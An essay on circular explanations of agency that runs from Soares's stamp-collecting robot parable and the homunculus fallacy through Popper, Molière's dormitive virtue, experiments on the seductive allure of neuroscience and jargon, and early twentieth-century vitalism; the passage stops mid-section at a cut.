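# Explaining Choice Without Assuming It: Circular Accounts of Agents and What Replaces Them

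## The stamp-collecting robot and the two mistakes made about it

An agent is anything that picks among the actions open to it, such as a person, a rat in a maze, or a chess program. People usually explain what an agent does by citing something it wanted. Some theories go further and hold that all agents of a certain kind always act to maximize the same quantity. This quantity has been pleasure in theories of human motivation, utility in some readings of economics, and reward in research on learning in animals and machines.

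Critics of such theories complain that the quantity often explains nothing. Saying that a thing chooses whatever raises a number inside it does little to explain how it can choose at all. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this complaint in *The Stamp Collector* (2015), a short parable about a robot that he published on his blog, Minding Our Way.

In the story, a group of naive philosophers come across a robot that collects trinkets. Whatever choice they offer it, the robot takes the option that leaves the most stamps in its inventory. It ignores dice, bottle caps, aluminium cans and sticks, unless it predicts it can trade them for stamps in the next turn or two. So the philosophers call it the stamp collector. Later they discover computers, and work out that the robot is a program running on a processor in its head. The program is too complicated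 for them to understand, but they can tell that it has only a few sensors, on the robot's eyes and inside its inventory, and uses them to build a model of the world.

This worries one of them. He reasons that the robot cannot be a stamp collector after all, because it has no access to its real inventory, only to a model it has built in its head. A colleague agrees that the name was a mistake and argues that, since the inventory is outside the head, the robot "must be maximizing its internal stamp counter". The others nod and stop wondering how the stamp collector works.

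Two terms from the philosophy of science help describe what went wrong. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) called the description of what needs explaining the explanandum, and the statements offered to explain it the explanans. (Later writers often use "explanandum" for the phenomenon itself.) Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The explanandum is that the column drops for a moment and then rises. The explanans is that the glass warms first and expands, which leaves the mercury more room, and that the heat then reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does. The drop and the rise follow from these facts and the laws behind them, so someone who had known the facts and laws beforehand could have predicted both. Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have supported such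 a prediction.

The fact to be explained is that the robot reliably picks whichever option leads to the most stamps. The philosophers' explanation is that it maximises its counter. A counter, here and in theories of pleasure or utility, is the single quantity that an agent is said to maximise. The robot's memory may well contain a register that holds a count of stamps, and the philosophers were not wrong to believe in one. They were wrong about what the register is for and how much it explains.

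### What the program has access to

The philosophers assumed that the program is closer to its counter than to its stamps in a way that matters, because it can access the counter directly but has to infer the stamps through sensors. Soares denies this. The counter is a register, a piece of hardware made of circuits whose electrical states represent a number. To use the number, the processor has to fetch it along wires, and the fetch can go wrong. If a stray particle flips a bit, the program will carry on with the wrong number, just as it would if someone stuck tape over the inventory sensor. If the program lacks "true access" to the stamps, it lacks true access to the register in the same sense. The program also affects both through physical causes, though the chain to the stamps is longer and runs through motors and arms.

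This defeats the philosophers' argument that the robot is after the counter rather than the stamps. The argument depends on the premise that a system can only pursue what it has true access to. If the premise is true, it rules out the counter as well as the stamps, and the robot is not pursuing anything. If it is false, nobody has given a reason why the robot can't be after stamps.

The chain from processor to register is much shorter and more reliable than the chain from processor to stamps, but that is a difference of degree, and it would be an odd basis for deciding what the robot is trying to achieve. A woman who posts a letter controls the envelope far better than she controls whether her friend abroad reads it, and nobody concludes that she wrote the letter for the sake of the envelope.

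The philosophers were right that the robot acts on its world model, the internal states that vary with its surroundings and that the program uses to predict what its actions would bring about. If someone fools its sensors, the robot will reach for stamps that aren't there. But this explains how the robot pursues its goal without settling what the goal is.

Soares blames what he calls the homunculus error for making the counter seem so much nearer. "Homunculus" is Latin for "little man", and according to Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, it originally named the tiny preformed people that thinkers in the Aristotelian tradition placed in the embryo to explain how it could become an adult. In the philosophy of mind, a homunculus is an inner agent assumed to have the ability that needs explaining. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Homunculus problem* describes the usual picture,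 which the philosopher Daniel Dennett named the "Cartesian theater", in which a mind watches its perceptions on a screen, decides what to do about them, and sends commands to the muscles. If the robot had an operator like this in its head, the philosophers would have a point, because he could read the counter off his screen but would know about the inventory only by report. But the robot has only a program, which is itself a physical process, and for that program the memory is one more part of the world.

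### Choosing explained by choosing

Even if the philosophers dropped the idea about access, they would still have explained nothing, because they made another mistake. They wanted to know how a machine could select outcomes with more stamps, and they answered that it selects outcomes with a higher counter. This answer assumes the ability to select, which is what they were trying to explain. Anyone who was baffled by how a machine could choose according to stamps should be just as baffled by how it could choose according to a counter.

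Soares compares this to saying that a wall is red because it consists of tiny red atoms. He also compares it to the old idea that living flesh obeys the mind because it contains élan vital, a supposed life force that dead flesh lacks. Just as an explanation of redness has to refer to things that are not red, an explanation of choice has to refer to things that do not choose.

Someone can make either mistake without the other. The explanation "The robot takes stamps because it wants them, and picks whatever will get it the most" makes no error about access, because it puts the goal outside the robot's head, but it doesn't explain how the robot chooses. Conversely, an engineer might wrongly believe that programs can only pursue the contents of their own registers, yet describe, circuit by circuit, a program that predicts the future value of a register for each possible action and outputs the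 action with the highest prediction. Her description does explain a way of choosing, though this robot may not work that way. Soares grants that someone could build such a machine, and that a test could show whether the robot is one.

The names are a bit confusing because other writers use "homunculus" mainly for the mistake of explaining choice by choice. In *Homunculus Fallacy*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, abramdemski defines the fallacy as explaining agency or consciousness by appeal to a module that solves that very problem. The classic case is an account of vision in which the retina records an image, the optic nerve carries it to the visual cortex, and the cortex passes it to the rest of the brain, which "sees" it. Explaining how the rest of the brain sees then requires the same story again, without end. One word understandably came to cover both mistakes, since the imaginary operator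 in the robot's head reads the counter directly, which is the error about access, and also does the choosing.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, thinks that whether it is a mistake to explain a capacity by a part that has the same capacity depends on the question. Suppose surgeons found an intelligent little man inside someone's head, handling all its inputs and outputs. That would explain a good deal about how this person avoids walls and keeps up a conversation, but it would not explain what seeing is, since the little man sees too. In Sober's terms, the repetition is harmless when explaining a token (one particular event) and useless when explaining a type (a kind of event). Figdor goes further and holds that repetition may leave an explanation incomplete, which is different from making it circular. For example, a machine can lift boxes because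 a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers, and nobody objects that lifting appears twice in that explanation.

These points seem right to me-free readers of the parable or not, and they narrow the charge against the philosophers without lifting it.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "Both points seem right, and they narrow the charge against the philosophers without lifting it."]

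Finding a counter in the robot could help explain why it took one particular stamp, if somebody had traced how the counter connects to the sensors and the arms. Sober's surgeons had looked inside, but the philosophers could not read the robot's program and inferred the counter from a faulty argument about access. They also wanted to know how such a thing can choose at all, which is a question about a type.

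### The explanation Soares wants instead

An intentional explanation cites beliefs, desires, goals or choices. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, gives the everyday example of a man who opened the window because he wanted fresh air and thought that opening it would help. An intentional explanation of the robot's behavior would be that it wanted stamps and believed there was one in the left-hand box. A reductive explanation, the kind Soares asks for, derives a capacity of a whole from the arrangement of parts that lack that capacity. The robot's computer runs a program that uses sense data to build a model of the world, including the number of stamps in the inventory. The program uses the model to predict how many stamps each available action would lead to, then outputs the action with the highest prediction.

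A few logic gates can compare two numbers and pass on the larger, and no logic gate collects stamps. The counter hypothesis depends entirely on the word "maximising", and the philosophers never say how the hardware does that. It sounds like the same sort of explanation as the logic gates because it mentions a piece of hardware.

None of this makes intentional explanations bad. Dennett (1974) notes that social scientists can often stop at them, as when they say that the voters elected the Democrat because they were working men and believed the Republican was against labour. They leave psychologists to explain how there come to be creatures we can so usefully treat as knowledgeable and rational. The philosophers were asking a question of the kind left to psychologists, but they answered it with an intentional explanation.

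Soares had a practical reason for caring about this. The parable belongs to a series of posts on guilt as a motive, which he introduced under his forum name in *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015). That post describes people with a vague, listless guilt, who often believe that humans only ever do what they want and that altruism does not exist. The parable is his first reply to such beliefs. One argument for them is that people are stuck inside their heads, so they can only care about what is in there. This is the philosophers' argument about the robot, applied to people. Soares follows the parable with a second story, about humans and pleasure, and ends by telling his readers that they can care about the outer world.

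The parable supports the claim that people can act for the sake of something outside their brains. If the argument about access fails, having a brain does not stop them from doing so. The parable doesn't show how often people really do.

### How the choice comes about, and why there is a chooser

Someone who asks "why did it choose that?" may want to know how the robot's parts produced the choice, or why there is a robot that makes such choices. A description of the program answers the first question. The answer to the second might be that somebody wanted stamps and built a machine to get them. Both answers can be true at once, but neither can replace the other. If the philosophers were asking why the robot exists, the counter would not answer their question either, because it does not explain why anyone built a machine around it.

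Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?* traces this distinction in biology to 1937, when Baker, who studied bird seasonality, separated questions about how a trait works from questions about its evolutionary history and function. In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr called the answers proximate and ultimate causes. The proximate causes of migration include how birds' brains navigate, and the ultimate causes lie in how migration evolved. Mayr held that the two kinds of cause answer different questions and don't compete. Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) report in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* that his account remains widely accepted, though they ask in their subtitle whether the dichotomy is still useful.

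In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (2004) draws a related distinction that fits machines better. A triggering cause is an event that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever makes the trigger have that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Ludwig explains the same distinction with a thermostat. A drop below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater, but it starts the heater rather than the washing machine because of how someone wired the system earlier.

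The robot's hardware and programming are in the machine now, so describing them is part of explaining how a choice comes about, while the person who wired it belongs to its history. When the robot sees a stamp and takes it, the sight of the stamp triggers the movement, the program makes that sight lead to that movement, and the robot has that program because a programmer wrote it.

One of Ludwig's thought experiments helps distinguish the robot's program from its history. Suppose someone has existed for exactly five minutes. We would still naturally explain what he does by his reasons, although he has almost no past. Ludwig uses the case against Dretske, who holds that reasons explain behaviour through the agent's learning history, but it also applies to the robot. If an exact duplicate of the robot formed by chance this morning, it would go after stamps by the same steps as the original,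 and the same description of the program would explain how, even though nobody had built the duplicate to collect stamps.

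## What makes an explanation circular, and why circular ones satisfy

People call an explanation circular for two reasons. One is that the only evidence for the explanation is the thing it is supposed to explain. The other is that the explanation relies on parts that already have the property that needed explaining, so the same question comes up again about those parts. "It maximises its counter" is open to both complaints, and fixing one fault may not fix the other.

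### Evidence that comes only from the thing explained

The philosopher Karl Popper (1996), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, illustrates the lack of evidence with a short dialogue. A woman asks a man why the sea is so rough today, and he answers that Neptune is very angry. When she asks how he knows, he points at the waves and adds that the sea is always rough when Neptune is angry.

"The sea is rough because the sea is rough" meets two of Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements for a sound explanation. It is true, and the roughness follows from it, since any statement follows from itself. They exclude mere repetition by also requiring that the explaining statements contain general laws and that the derivation need those laws. Explaining the rough sea by Neptune's anger is slightly better than repetition, since anger and waves are at least different things. Popper accordingly treats this sort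 of circularity as a matter of degree and calls the Neptune explanation "almost circular".

His remedy is to require that an explanation have testable consequences other than the thing it explains. If, in the story about the sea god, Neptune's anger also caused earthquakes, or he lost his temper whenever a ship sailed without a sacrifice, somebody could check his mood without looking at the waves. The theory would then no longer be circular, though it would very probably turn out to be false.

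The planet Neptune makes a good contrast with the god. Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted for it, and Adams and Le Verrier proposed that an undiscovered planet was pulling it off course. Mayer (2012) concedes that they were trying to escape a falsification, which people usually regard as a mark of pseudoscience. But astronomers could look for the planet, and when Galle looked he found it. Until then the evidence for the planet had been no more independent than the evidence for the god's anger, since it consisted of the very motion that the planet was supposed to explain. The difference was that Galle might have found nothing. (Le Verrier later proposed a planet called Vulcan to account for an oddity in the orbit of Mercury, and nobody ever found it.)

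Popper treats two requirements as one here. He asks for independent evidence, then restates this, "in other words", as a demand that the explanans be independently testable. For a while the planet met only the second requirement, which seems perfectly acceptable for a new hypothesis. An explanation is much worse off if nobody can say what independent evidence for it would look like.

Independent evidence can also be irrelevant to what is being explained. Suppose someone combines "the sea is rough today" with "these plums are juicy" and "all ravens are black", and offers the conjunction as an explanation of the rough sea. The conjunction entails that the sea is rough, and it has other consequences that anyone can test separately, for example by biting a plum. It is still useless as an explanation, because the plums and the ravens have nothing to do with the sea. So the independent evidence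 has to bear on the part of the explanans that does the explaining. Popper tries to ensure this by requiring universal laws, which people can test in other places and at other times. Today's rough sea then becomes one instance of a reproducible effect.

### Parts that already have the property

Soares's red atoms are a different kind of failure, one that better evidence would not fix. If a wall were made of bricks pressed from red dust, you could see through a magnifying glass that every grain is red. "The wall is red because the grains are red" would then have excellent independent evidence, and it would be enough for a decorator who wanted to know why this wall doesn't match the one next to it. But it would not explain how anything comes to be red. That explanation would have to cover which wavelengths of light a surface absorbs and reflects, and what the reflected light does in an eye.

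Sober's surgeons, who find a little man inside someone's head, are in the same position as the woman with the magnifying glass. They have evidence, since they can see the little man, but their explanation is circular. The speaker who blames the rough sea on Neptune's anger has the opposite problem. His explanation isn't circular, because anger isn't a kind of roughness, and its only fault is that he has no evidence for it.

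A good explanation of a property can appeal to things that also have it. A wall has a mass of two tonnes because it consists of a great many atoms, each with a small mass, and the small masses add up (apart from a tiny correction for the energy that binds the atoms together). So avoiding circularity does not always require explaining a property by things that lack it.

The rule becomes too weak if it only requires the parts to lack the exact property being explained. It would then allow an explanation of a two-tonne mass in terms of atoms, since no atom has a mass of two tonnes. But it would also allow the philosophers' explanation, because the thing in the robot's head that supposedly maximises the counter chooses numbers rather than stamps.

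A better test of circularity is what the person asking wants to know. Someone who asks why the wall has a mass of two tonnes rather than one takes it for granted that things have mass and wants to know where this amount comes from. The number of atoms and their masses answer her question. Someone who asks why anything has mass at all doesn't get an answer from hearing that atoms have it. Physicists have looked elsewhere to explain why things have mass. The masses of the three quarks in a proton add up to only about one per cent of the proton's mass, and most of the rest comes from the energy of the quarks and of the field that holds them together.

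So the rule should apply only to accounts of how anything can have a property at all. Such an account must not rely on things that have the property, but an account of why one particular thing has it, or has so much of it, may. This restriction matches Sober's distinction between types and tokens. The restricted rule still counts against the philosophers, because they were asking about a type.

The restricted rule also doesn't imply that the property was never real. Popper remarks that a car is made of parts that aren't cars, and a piece of cheese of parts that aren't cheese, and that nobody should conclude that cars and cheese are illusions. He complains that even Bertrand Russell wrote as if physicists had shown matter to be an illusion by explaining its structure. Likewise, explaining the robot's choosing by parts that don't choose gives no reason to think that the robot doesn't choose.

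### Whether the demand for reduction defeats itself

A critic might object that reduction has to stop somewhere. We can explain redness by wavelengths, and wavelengths by electromagnetic fields, but eventually a physicist has to say that electrons simply have the charge they have. If physicists may stop there, why were the philosophers wrong to stop at the counter?

Leaving something unexplained is different from arguing in a circle. Newton wrote at the end of his *Principia* that he had explained the phenomena by the force of gravity but had not yet found the cause of gravity. He could still explain the tides, because "the moon's gravity pulls on the water" does not assume tides. Hempel and Oppenheim give an example in which a law is explained. Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth, whether or not anyone can say why Newton's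 laws hold. An explanation can leave almost anything unexplained except the thing somebody asked about, which is what the philosophers left unexplained.

Popper thinks that every explanation can be explained further, by a theory of higher universality. He rejects essentialism, his name for the idea that scientists should look for essences about which no further question arises. Descartes thought he had found the essence of bodies in extension, and some of Newton's followers thought they had found it in inertia and attraction. On Popper's view the task of science "constantly renews itself", and he sees no harm in that. His regress runs towards more general laws and not necessarily towards smaller parts, so there could be smallest particles and still be more to explain about them.

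But if Popper is wrong and some property really is basic, nobody will ever explain that property by things that lack it. The critic is right about this, and the restricted rule has to allow for it. The rule sets a condition that any account of a property must meet, but it can't guarantee that every property has an account. Somebody could then propose that choosing is itself basic, much as the vitalists proposed a special force for life.

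That proposal would have little in its favour. Physicists accept electric charge without an explanation because it explains so much else, from lightning to how salt dissolves, and because they can measure it to many decimal places. An unexplained power of choosing would explain little besides choices. The philosophers were also less justified than most in proposing it, since they had already worked out that their robot was a program running on a processor.

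### A checklist, and how the counter does on it

These points give three questions to ask of a suspicious explanation.

1. Is there evidence for the explanans apart from the explanandum, or at least some way to get it, and does that evidence bear on the part that does the explaining?
2. What could have happened that the explanation would have ruled out?
3. If the question was how anything can have a certain capacity, do the parts lack that capacity?

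The second question differs slightly from the first. A football coach may have solid evidence, such as heart monitor readings, that his players were nervous before a match. But if he says after a win that nerves sharpened them, and after a defeat that nerves made them play worse, he has explained neither result, even though his explanans has independent support.

The philosophers do badly on evidence because they inferred the counter without looking for it. They could have fixed this by opening the robot and finding the register. Their hypothesis is therefore more like the planet Neptune before Galle observed it than like the sea god.

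Whether the explanation rules anything out depends on what the philosophers mean by a counter. If they mean whatever number goes up when the robot gets what it seeks, the explanation rules out nothing. If the robot had hoarded bottle caps, they would have credited it with a bottle-cap counter, just as a theorist can fit a utility function to someone's choices after the fact. But if they mean the particular register that the inventory sensor feeds, an experiment could show the explanation to be false.

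No discovery about the register would help answer the third question, though. Even if engineers found the register where the philosophers predicted, and every experiment showed that the robot acts to raise it, someone would still have to describe the machinery that does the selecting.

### The dormitive virtue of opium

A famous example of an empty explanation comes at the end of Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to put people to sleep, and the examiners are delighted. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) took up the example in a study of how people judge such labels. They observe that the explanation seems vacuous if the label merely refers to the tendency it is supposed to explain, but that a label might also signal something explanatory.

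The candidate's only evidence for the virtue is that opium puts people to sleep, and a power to cause sleep is what the examiners asked about. But people who laugh at him tend to overlook that he does rule something out. He claims that the cause lies in the opium, and he could have been wrong. Patients might have dozed off because they were lying in a dark room, or because a doctor had told them they would. A sceptic could test the claim by slipping opium into one person's food and giving another person a harmless pill that looks like opium.

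Philosophers who defend explanation by dispositions emphasize that such explanations can be informative. A disposition, such as fragility or solubility, is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. If a vase breaks when the cat brushes past it, the owner learns from "it was fragile" that the cause was something about the vase and that the cat didn't hit it especially hard. Similarly, "there was opium in his wine, and opium puts people to sleep" is a good explanation of why one guest nodded off at dinner. The explanation can mention sleep because nobody was asking how opium causes it.

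The defenders also argue that naming a disposition means claiming that something underlies it. A lump of sugar is soluble even when it is dry, so something about dry sugar must make it dissolve when put in water. On this view, the candidate was claiming that something about opium causes sleep, and leaving it to be identified later. Chemists and pharmacologists eventually did so. Early in the nineteenth century, chemists isolated morphine, the main active ingredient of opium, and in the 1970s researchers identified the receptors on nerve cells to which it binds. This binding makes the cells less active, so they pass on fewer signals. The account meets the third item on the checklist because neither the molecule nor the receptor is sleepy, and it meets the first because people can study the binding in a dish without putting anyone to sleep.

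Popper is more critical of hidden powers. His example is the "spirit of wine" in wine, an inherent principle that is supposed to make a thing act as it does. He says that such principles explain nothing and that they led people to neglect relational properties, those that a thing has only with respect to something else. Later findings about opium partly support him. Opium acts on receptors in the sleeper, and a drug that blocks them, such as naloxone, stops opium from working without altering it. The candidate was therefore about half right to locate the cause in the drug, since the effect also depends on the sleeper's receptors.

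The defence seems sound, but it doesn't rescue the candidate, because his examiners knew that opium was the cause and had asked him how it worked. "Dormitive virtue" would have been harmless as a provisional label for something unknown, but everybody on the stage took it for an answer, as the philosophers did with the counter.

### Experiments on why empty explanations please

Psychologists have tested how easily people are taken in like this. Weisberg and colleagues ran the best-known experiments in 2008. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes those experiments and reports a new version of them.

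Participants read about a psychological finding and rated an explanation of it from −3 to +3. One of the 18 findings was that people who know a fact, such as that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut, overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The circular one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know than when judging what they know themselves, which repeats the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans trace the effect to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. As with Popper's juicy plums, scientists could check this claim separately, but it adds nothing about why the mistake happens.

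The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The remark about the brain raised the ratings of circular explanations from novices and students, but not those from experts. The experts liked good explanations less when they came with superfluous neuroscience.

*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that people like longer explanations, but that neuroscience also made explanations more appealing, separately from length. When 255 people compared a good explanation with a bad one, they generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. In a further study with 159 people, a plain reference to the brain had the same effect as technical jargon.

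The effect is real but small on average. Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations from non-experts. They found a Hedges' *g* of 0.25 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31), which is a difference between averages of about a quarter of a standard deviation. They estimated that the effect in a given setting might lie anywhere between −0.22 and 0.72, because results varied a great deal between experiments. They also saw signs that some null results had gone unpublished, which would make the true average smaller, though they thought differences between kinds of study might account for part of the pattern.

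The effect of irrelevant neuroscience depended on what people were rating. Bennett and McLaughlin found a *g* of 0.28 in experiments that asked how satisfying or good an explanation was, or how well people felt they understood it, but only 0.09 in experiments that asked whether people agreed with the material. So irrelevant neuroscience increases people's sense of understanding much more than it changes their beliefs. Not all of these experiments used circular explanations (some were about verdicts in mock trials), so the average of 0.25 doesn't measure how much irrelevant neuroscience boosts a circular explanation.

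Väth and colleagues got mixed results. From 2008 to 2022 they gave the item about knowing facts to biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen. In the years they analysed, 887 students each rated one version from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of good explanations from 0.83 to 0.28, while circular explanations got about zero either way. The preregistered online study used all 18 findings and collected 1,624 ratings from 430 people. There, superfluous neuroscience raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise. In the 2008 study it had helped circular explanations more than good ones, but the online study found no clear sign of that.

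Good explanations also scored higher in the online study, but by a surprisingly small margin. Väth and colleagues report averages of 0.89 for good explanations and 0.20 for circular ones, compared with 0.88 and −0.28 in the original study. Even some people with several years in academia gave two or three points to a restatement. The smaller gap may not mean much, because the study fell short of the 1,000 participants the researchers had hoped for, and which finding was being explained affected the ratings about as much as the quality of the explanation did.

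Other experiments suggest that the effect doesn't depend on mentioning brains. Hopkins and colleagues (2016), cited by Väth and colleagues, found that in several sciences people favour explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, even when this reductive information is logically irrelevant. This is a problem for anyone who asks for reductive explanations, because they may settle for the mere mention of something that sounds like a part, such as a "stamp counter".

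A bare label can have some of the same appeal. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) report in their review, *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, that people prefer explanations that add a vacuous label for the phenomenon, citing Giffin and colleagues. People may not even need a label to feel that they understand something. In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan tested in China the idea that people fail to distinguish what they know from what others know. Participants rated their own understanding of unfamiliar phenomena more highly even though nobody had explained anything to them.

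Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) give the fullest account of why this happens in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, which reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One topic was the flash of light that some candy gives off when crushed. The circular explanation was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. A version with jargon added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Among 737 people, satisfaction with the circular explanations averaged 2.81 without jargon, and adding jargon raised it by 0.68 points. For complete explanations, which described each step between the crushing and the light, adding jargon made no detectable difference, and replacing ordinary words with jargon lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points.

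Cruz and Lombrozo argue that people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. In an experiment with 1,014 people, participants saw fewer gaps in a circular explanation when it contained jargon, and this accounted for part of the increase in their satisfaction with it. They can't have learned much from the terms themselves, because invented words such as "dryholysis" worked too. The effect also doesn't seem to come just from jargon making the source sound expert, because jargon did that for complete explanations too without making them more satisfying.

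This doesn't fully agree with the online study by Väth and colleagues, where neuroscience seemed to help both good and circular explanations. Cruz and Lombrozo had far more participants, but the experiments that first compared circular and complete explanations used only three topics. Väth and colleagues found that the topic can matter a lot. The claim that people expect unfamiliar terms to fill gaps has better support than the claim that only circular explanations benefit.

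The expectation is reasonable. When a doctor uses a word that a patient doesn't know, there is usually an explanation behind it, and researchers eventually found one for opium. But the patient is wrong to feel that they understand the explanation just from hearing the word.

Cruz and Lombrozo also found two ways to weaken the feeling. In one experiment, they asked 1,026 people a follow-up question that only a reader of the complete explanation could answer. After trying to answer it, people who had read the circular version were less impressed by its jargon. In another, 512 people tried to write explanations themselves. Their satisfaction with the circular explanations that contained jargon then fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose slightly. One of the naive philosophers could have tried the same thing by explaining to the others how a number in a register gets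 an arm to reach for a stamp.

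## Élan vital, entelechy and biological agency

Soares compared the stamp counter to élan vital, the force that supposedly makes living flesh obey the mind. Vitalism, an old view with many versions, holds that living things depend on something that physics and chemistry leave out. People now mention it mostly as a warning, but the vitalists of the early twentieth century had arguments, and one of them had very good experiments. How their idea failed still matters because critics accuse a movement in present-day biology of repeating the failure.

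### Driesch's half embryos

In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux pushed a hot needle into one of the two cells of a frog embryo that had just divided for the first time. The other cell went on to form half an embryo. This fitted Roux's mosaic theory, which held that each early cell carries what it needs to form one part of the body.

Hans Driesch, who began as a follower of Roux, tried a similar experiment with sea urchins in 1891. He separated the first two cells by shaking the embryos hard in sea water, whereas Roux had killed one of the two. Each cell at first divided as if the other were still attached, and formed an open bowl, half of the hollow ball that a sea urchin embryo normally becomes. Driesch expected to find half an embryo the next morning, but he found a whole one, which was unusually small but grew into a complete larva. Later he got whole larvae from single cells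 of four-cell embryos. He also squashed embryos between glass plates, so that the cells ended up with the wrong neighbours, and they still grew into normal larvae once he released them.

*Revisiting the Logical Empiricist Criticisms of Vitalism* (Chen, 2019) describes how these results led Driesch to his doctrine of entelechy. Driesch called the early embryo a "harmonious equipotential system". It is equipotential because any of its cells could form any part of the larva, and harmonious because together the cells form one well-proportioned larva. He argued that no machine could do this. A clock sawn in half does not become two small clocks. He concluded that something other than a machine must be arranging the cells, and he named it "entelechy", a word he took from Aristotle. He presented the mature version of the argument in his Gifford Lectures, begun in Aberdeen in 1907.

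Driesch held that entelechy acts on the embryo without adding energy to it. It suspends chemical reactions that would otherwise go ahead and releases them when the embryo needs them. This sounds a lot like a homunculus, because anything that releases reactions at the right moment has to register the embryo's state and what the finished larva requires. That is roughly the ability Driesch wanted to explain. Chen reports that Philipp Frank, a physicist and philosopher who was among Driesch's severest critics, nevertheless denied that Driesch had introduced anything soul-like.

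Whoever is right about that, the argument has a simpler weakness, which is that many physical things, unlike clocks, still work when cut in half. A bar magnet cut in two becomes two magnets, each with a north and a south pole.

### Bergson's label

The French philosopher Henri Bergson introduced the phrase "élan vital" in *Creative Evolution* (1907). Driesch had asked how an embryo takes shape, whereas Bergson was asking about evolution as a whole. He thought that a single impetus had passed from one generation to the next since life began, dividing among the diverging lines of descent. One of his main pieces of evidence was that a scallop's eyes have a retina, a cornea and a lens, much as ours do, although the two lineages separated before either had such eyes. Bergson couldn't believe that an accumulation of accidents had produced the same complicated organ twice, and concluded that both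 lines still carried the original impetus.

Biologists now say that natural selection favoured similar solutions to the same optical problem, and that the two lineages also inherited some of the same genes, such as *Pax6*, which takes part in eye development in many animals. Bergson was right that the lineages had something in common from the start, but it was DNA rather than an élan vital.

He knew that people accused vitalists of answering the question with the question itself. His reply was that a vital principle may not explain much, but "it is at least a sort of label affixed to our ignorance". It reminds us now and then that we don't know something, while mechanism invites us to forget it. (He was speaking of other people's vital principles. He doubted that each organism could have one of its own, because he thought organisms were not separate enough from each other. Driesch's sea urchins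 illustrate the difficulty, since it is hard to say whether an embryo with one entelechy has two after a good shake.)

This is a reasonable defence of a label, and the medical candidate in Molière's play could have defended his dormitive virtue the same way. The biologist Julian Huxley joked that one might as well explain the movement of a train by an "élan locomotif". But Bergson and Driesch also claimed that mechanical explanations of life were bound to fail, which nobody can establish just by not knowing of one that works.

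### Curiosity, and the story about urea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, doubts that élan vital counts as even a fake explanation. In *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* (2007), he says it was mainly a curiosity-stopper. Someone asks why their hand moves when they want it to, hears "élan vital", and feels they now know. But unless they had already observed it, they couldn't say whether the hand will give off heat or absorb it. The answer fits every observation equally well, so it gives no reason to expect one over another.

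Yudkowsky lists four signs of such an answer. It satisfies curiosity without guiding expectations. It posits a blank substance or force instead of a mechanism with moving parts. Its proponents take pride in how far the phenomenon lies beyond ordinary science, and the phenomenon remains as mysterious as before. To illustrate the pride, he quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range" of any scientific inquiry so far.

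The description suits Kelvin better than Driesch. Entelechy specified no mechanism, but Driesch started as a mechanist and came to the idea after years of experiments. He later left the laboratory for a career in philosophy, so perhaps his own curiosity about mechanisms had stopped, but other embryologists continued to divide sea urchin embryos.

Yudkowsky also repeats a popular story that the chemist Friedrich Wöhler dealt vitalism a major blow by synthesising urea, a component of urine. Readers who commented on *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* objected that if the synthesis counted against élan vital, then élan vital had ruled something out and can't have fitted every observation equally well. The reply in the thread conceded the point, but said that even the vaguest mystery rules out somebody finding an explanation that isn't mysterious.

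Vitalism did not collapse when Wöhler made urea from ammonium cyanate in 1828. He boasted to the chemist Jacob Berzelius that he could make it without a kidney, but he also pointed out that chemists obtained their cyanates from animal materials, so a believer could say that the vital force had come in with the ingredients. One of the Kelvin passages that Yudkowsky quotes dates from 1852, and Driesch and Bergson were writing almost eighty years after the synthesis. In 1944 the historian Douglas McKie called the story that the synthesis ended vitalism a chemical legend. The belief that only living bodies can make organic compounds faded gradually, as chemists learned to make more of them.

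The belief that nobody would ever make an organic compound without a living body was a testable prediction, and it was false. Driesch's claim was different. He could have accepted every synthesis in the textbooks, because he wanted to know what puts the compounds in the right places. So the commenters may be right about the vitalists who made claims about compounds, and Yudkowsky may be right about those who only invoked a force.

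### An entelechy without laws

The usual objection to vitalism today is that everything is physical, so there can't be any vital forces. Chen shows that the logical empiricists, who led the philosophical attack on Driesch, rejected vitalism for a different reason. They rejected all metaphysics, and considered the claim that "everything is ultimately matter" as empty as its denial. Hempel thought only further research could settle whether the laws of biology reduce to those of physics.

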